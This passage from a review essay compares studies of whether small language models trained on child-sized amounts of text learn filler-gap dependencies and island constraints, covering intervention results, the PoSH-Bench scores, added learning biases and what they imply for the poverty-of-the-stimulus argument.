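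For questions, MAX ODDS rose from about 0.8 at 1 million words to 3 at 10 million and 10.6 at 100 million. The intervention therefore changed the odds between the two possible next tokens by factors of about 2, 20 and 40,000, respectively. The table gives the results at 100 million words.

| Direction learned from | Tested on | MAX ODDS |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
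| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

Desai and Nair conclude that the model has some shared structure but generalises much better to new items than to new constructions. A direction from topicalisation had 74% of the effect on questions that a direction from questions had. With the two constructions swapped, the figure was 63%. Parts of their paper say that the knowledge does not carry over to other constructions at all, which these figures don't support.

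Desai and Nair had predicted that questions would be the better source of transfer because they are far more common, but topicalisation was. One explanation they offer is that the model had developed a representation specific to questions, while its handling of topicalisation relied on something more general. The result may not be stable enough to need an explanation. In later versions, after up to ten passes through the corpus, they report similar transfer in both directions, although they describe the difference as persisting in the caption to one of their graphs.

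A bigger problem is that the directions may represent only the end of the sentence. In both constructions, the intervention should replace "him" with a punctuation mark, a question mark in one and a full stop in the other, so such a direction could transfer between them. Boguraev and colleagues had tested for this in Pythia. Desai and Nair report no such control and list punctuation among the limitations of their materials, so their transfer results are weaker evidence of a shared filler signal than the Pythia results.

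Animacy had two separate effects, which are easy to confuse because they are almost the same size:

- Directions worked better when the training and test sentences matched in animacy than when they didn't, by 0.67.
- Scores were higher for animate sentences than for inanimate ones, by 0.68.

Only the matching effect is evidence about whether people and things share a signal. The other effect could arise because the model handles sentences about people better, perhaps because its training text contains more of them. Both figures appear to be averages over training, including early versions in which nothing had much effect, so they may understate the difference in the final model. Even so, a difference of 0.67 changes the odds by a factor of only about 2. In this model, as in Pythia, the signal depends partly on animacy.

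### Is the model late?

Desai and Nair argue that the model learns too slowly to resemble a child. Infants are sensitive to the dependency at 18 months, but the model showed only a weak effect at 10 million words, which Desai and Nair equate with ages two to five. Strong effects, with scores above 8, appeared after about 50 million words.

The age at which a child has heard a given number of words is uncertain. Hearing 10 million words takes 10 months at Frank's fastest rate and more than eight years at the slowest. The infants in the listening experiment could therefore have heard more or fewer words than the 10-million-word version of the model was trained on.

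There is also no way to convert MAX ODDS into an infant's listening preference. Desai and Nair's thresholds for weak and strong effects come from work on the Pythia models, not from children. An infant might listen longer to a grammatical question because of a representation that would score 3 on this scale if it could be measured. The infants also heard very simple sentences, like "Which dog should the cat bump?" A better comparison would give the same sentences to the saved versions of the model and measure surprisal.

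Chang and colleagues' results do suggest that a 10-million-word model would struggle, but their sentences were much longer than the infants'.

### Choosing between whole sentences

Yang and colleagues covered the ages in between, with training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has nine sets of 500 minimal pairs and compares the probabilities of whole sentences, as BLiMP does. Three of the nine sets test islands, and the others test the formation of yes/no questions, reflexives such as "herself", and the contraction "wanna".

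To find out whether models can learn from indirect evidence, Yang and colleagues removed direct evidence from some of the training sets. For example, "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" shows a learner which "is" moves to the front, so they deleted such sentences. They did this for yes/no questions and reflexives but not for islands, so the island scores come from models trained on text from which no evidence about islands was deliberately removed.

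The Transformer's average island score was 68.2% after 10 million words of the filtered text and 81.5% after 100 million words of unfiltered text. The ordinary GPT-2 scored 95.1%. The average conceals large differences between islands:

| Model | Adjunct | Wh-clause | Complex noun phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model, 100 million words | 80.4% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
| Transformer, 10 million | 73.5% | 93.7% | 37.4% |
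| Transformer, 100 million | 94.3% | 84.9% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 97.4% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, scored above 90% on all nine sets, including those that don't test islands. Yang and colleagues asked it which of two sentences was grammatical, instead of comparing probabilities, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. They still leave little doubt that a frontier model can recognise simple island violations in English.

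The 5-gram model in the first row did well on two of the three islands, even though such a model generally cannot connect a filler with its gap. High scores on those two islands may therefore not show that the other models can make this connection. In the adjunct pairs, a model could prefer "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" to "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" just because questions rarely end with "seeing". Many of the wh-clause pairs differ only in "that" and "whether", so a model could choose correctly because "see that" is more common than "see whether".

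For complex noun phrases, the nearby words favor the ungrammatical sentence. The grammatical sentence is "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" and the ungrammatical one is "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", which ends in an ordinary phrase. This is the hardest of the three sets, and after 10 million words the Transformer scored no better than the 5-gram model. After 100 million it had clearly improved, but it still chose the wrong sentence in a third of the pairs.

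The filtering may have accidentally made this set harder. To remove evidence about yes/no questions, Yang and colleagues deleted every question they could find whose subject contained a relative clause. That would include any sentence resembling "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" At 30 million words, the Transformer scored 43.7% on complex noun phrases with the filtered text and 60.5% with the unfiltered text. A few examples of the grammatical sentence may therefore make a real difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because the scores varied considerably among the three models trained on each text.

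Yang and colleagues also collected results from children, whose tasks differed from the models' and included acting out sentences with toys. For adjunct islands, children's accuracy rose from 67% at age three to 78% at four, no better than the models'. For complex noun phrases, it rose from 55.3% at three to four years to 92.5% at four to five. The complex noun phrase result is the best evidence here that children learn an island constraint from less language than these networks need, although the difference in tasks could account for part of the gap.

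### Adding a learning bias

If the networks are slow because they lack a bias that children have, supplying one should help. Yang and colleagues tried three with 10 million words of text:

- To encourage hierarchical processing, they first trained a model on an artificial language of nested brackets.
- To supply syntax more directly, they guided a model's attention with the grammatical structure of each training sentence, as determined by a parser.
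- To imitate a young child's limited memory, they made a model favour recent words at first and gradually relaxed the restriction.

The parser-guided model did best on three general tests of grammar, and the memory restriction also helped on those tests. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were small and inconsistent. Parser guidance helped with yes/no questions and reflexives but not with islands, where combining bracket training with limited memory helped.

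These results fit poorly with the idea that networks need only a bias toward syntax. The bias with the most linguistic content gave no advantage on islands, while a combination of biases that included a general memory limit did. But Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, mostly with fixed settings, and none of the three was designed specifically to help with fillers and gaps. A bias that made a model start predicting a gap as soon as it processed a filler could have different effects.

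### Why the verdicts differ

Chang and colleagues think their results leave the poverty-of-the-stimulus question open, though they suspect that children have biases the models lack. Desai and Nair think that biases specific to language are needed. Yang and colleagues say that their results challenge the view that innate syntax is the only possible route to learning, but that learning as efficiently as humans do requires some further bias.

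Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. In a whole-sentence comparison, a model can succeed for any reason that makes the grammatical sentence more probable, including the frequency of "see that". The licensing score rules out many of these reasons because a model scores well only if the filler and the gap affect each other's probability. An intervention tests whether changing one part of the model's internal state changes its prediction. It can have a strong effect even if the model gets the sentence wrong without the intervention.

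So the same network could, without contradiction, pass Yang and colleagues' adjunct pairs, fail Chang and colleagues' licensing test for adjuncts, and have a direction that works in Desai and Nair's questions.

The models also differed in how many times they had been trained on the same text. Desai and Nair's model had been trained on 10 million words once and was a tenth of the way through its first pass over its training text. Chang and colleagues' model had made nine or ten passes over its 10 million words. Yang and colleagues stopped training when their model no longer improved, with an upper limit of about a hundred passes. Desai and Nair's figure of 3 might have been higher if they had used a model trained on 10 million words until it stopped improving, though a single pass is closer to what a child gets.

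The three groups also set different standards. Yang and colleagues count performance above chance as evidence of learning, so they find some learning at 10 million words. Chang and colleagues require reliable effects in the right direction, and Desai and Nair look for a strong effect by the age at which infants succeed. At 10 million words, the networks appear to have begun to learn the dependency in simple questions but to have learned very little about islands.

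### Does slow learning point to innate grammar?

Desai and Nair infer from the model's slowness that learners need biases specific to language. The model lacks such biases, but it also differs from a child in many other important ways, which could also explain its slowness. For example, as Desai and Nair note, their model learned from text alone, while children have speech, things to look at and people to talk to.

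Vision could help with missing objects. A child who hears "What is the dog eating?" while watching a dog with a bone can tell what "what" stands for. But blind children also learn language, as Yang and colleagues note, so sight cannot be essential. BabyLM entrants have trained models on images with captions, but according to Choshen and colleagues, none of those models beat the challenge's own baselines. No model trained with feedback from another model beat the best text-only entries either. These results show that extra kinds of input don't automatically help, although the inputs tested are poor imitations of a child's experience, since a caption is not a conversation about something both people can see.

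Speech contains pauses and intonation, which could mark the boundary after a topicalised phrase or the end of a clause. BabbleGPT does not test this well because its makers produced the speech sounds from written text. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's input, concludes that the composition of the input matters as well as its quantity, and recommends moving beyond transcripts. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger share of child-directed speech. They think this may mean that children notice something in their input that language models cannot, such as who is talking to them.

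Children also change as they grow. Frank modelled the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, using parents' reports of the words they said. In his model, the chance that a child says a particular word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P(says the word) = exp(θ − δ) / [1 + exp(θ − δ)]

Ability grows as κ times the logarithm of age. If κ is 1, each additional word of input counts as much as the last, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, so children got more out of each additional word as they grew older. The corresponding number was around 1 in GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, so each additional word helped the models about as much as the last.

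Better memory, faster processing and the habit of using known words to interpret new ones could all contribute to this acceleration. None of these has to be an innate grammatical bias, although Frank includes knowledge of syntax among what children use to learn more. His evidence concerns words, and some of the growth may reflect children's increasing ability to speak. Still, it shows that children can outpace a network at learning words, a difference that can be explained without fillers, gaps or islands.

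The choice of network matters too. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-BERT was the best model trained on 10 million words, scoring 81% on BLiMP, the general grammar benchmark. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words scored 75%. GPT-BERT has no built-in grammar. It is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the words on either side. Chang and colleagues left such hybrid models out to keep their comparison consistent, so it isn't known how GPT-BERT would do on their sentences.

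Bazin and colleagues conclude, rightly it seems, that small models have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that children need innate grammar. Supporters of innate biases can fairly point out that images, interaction and better-ordered text have so far helped small models little. Kobzeva and Kush's learner also shows that built-in assumptions about sentence structure can make learning much faster. But that result cannot establish that children have such assumptions, because it would hold even if they didn't.
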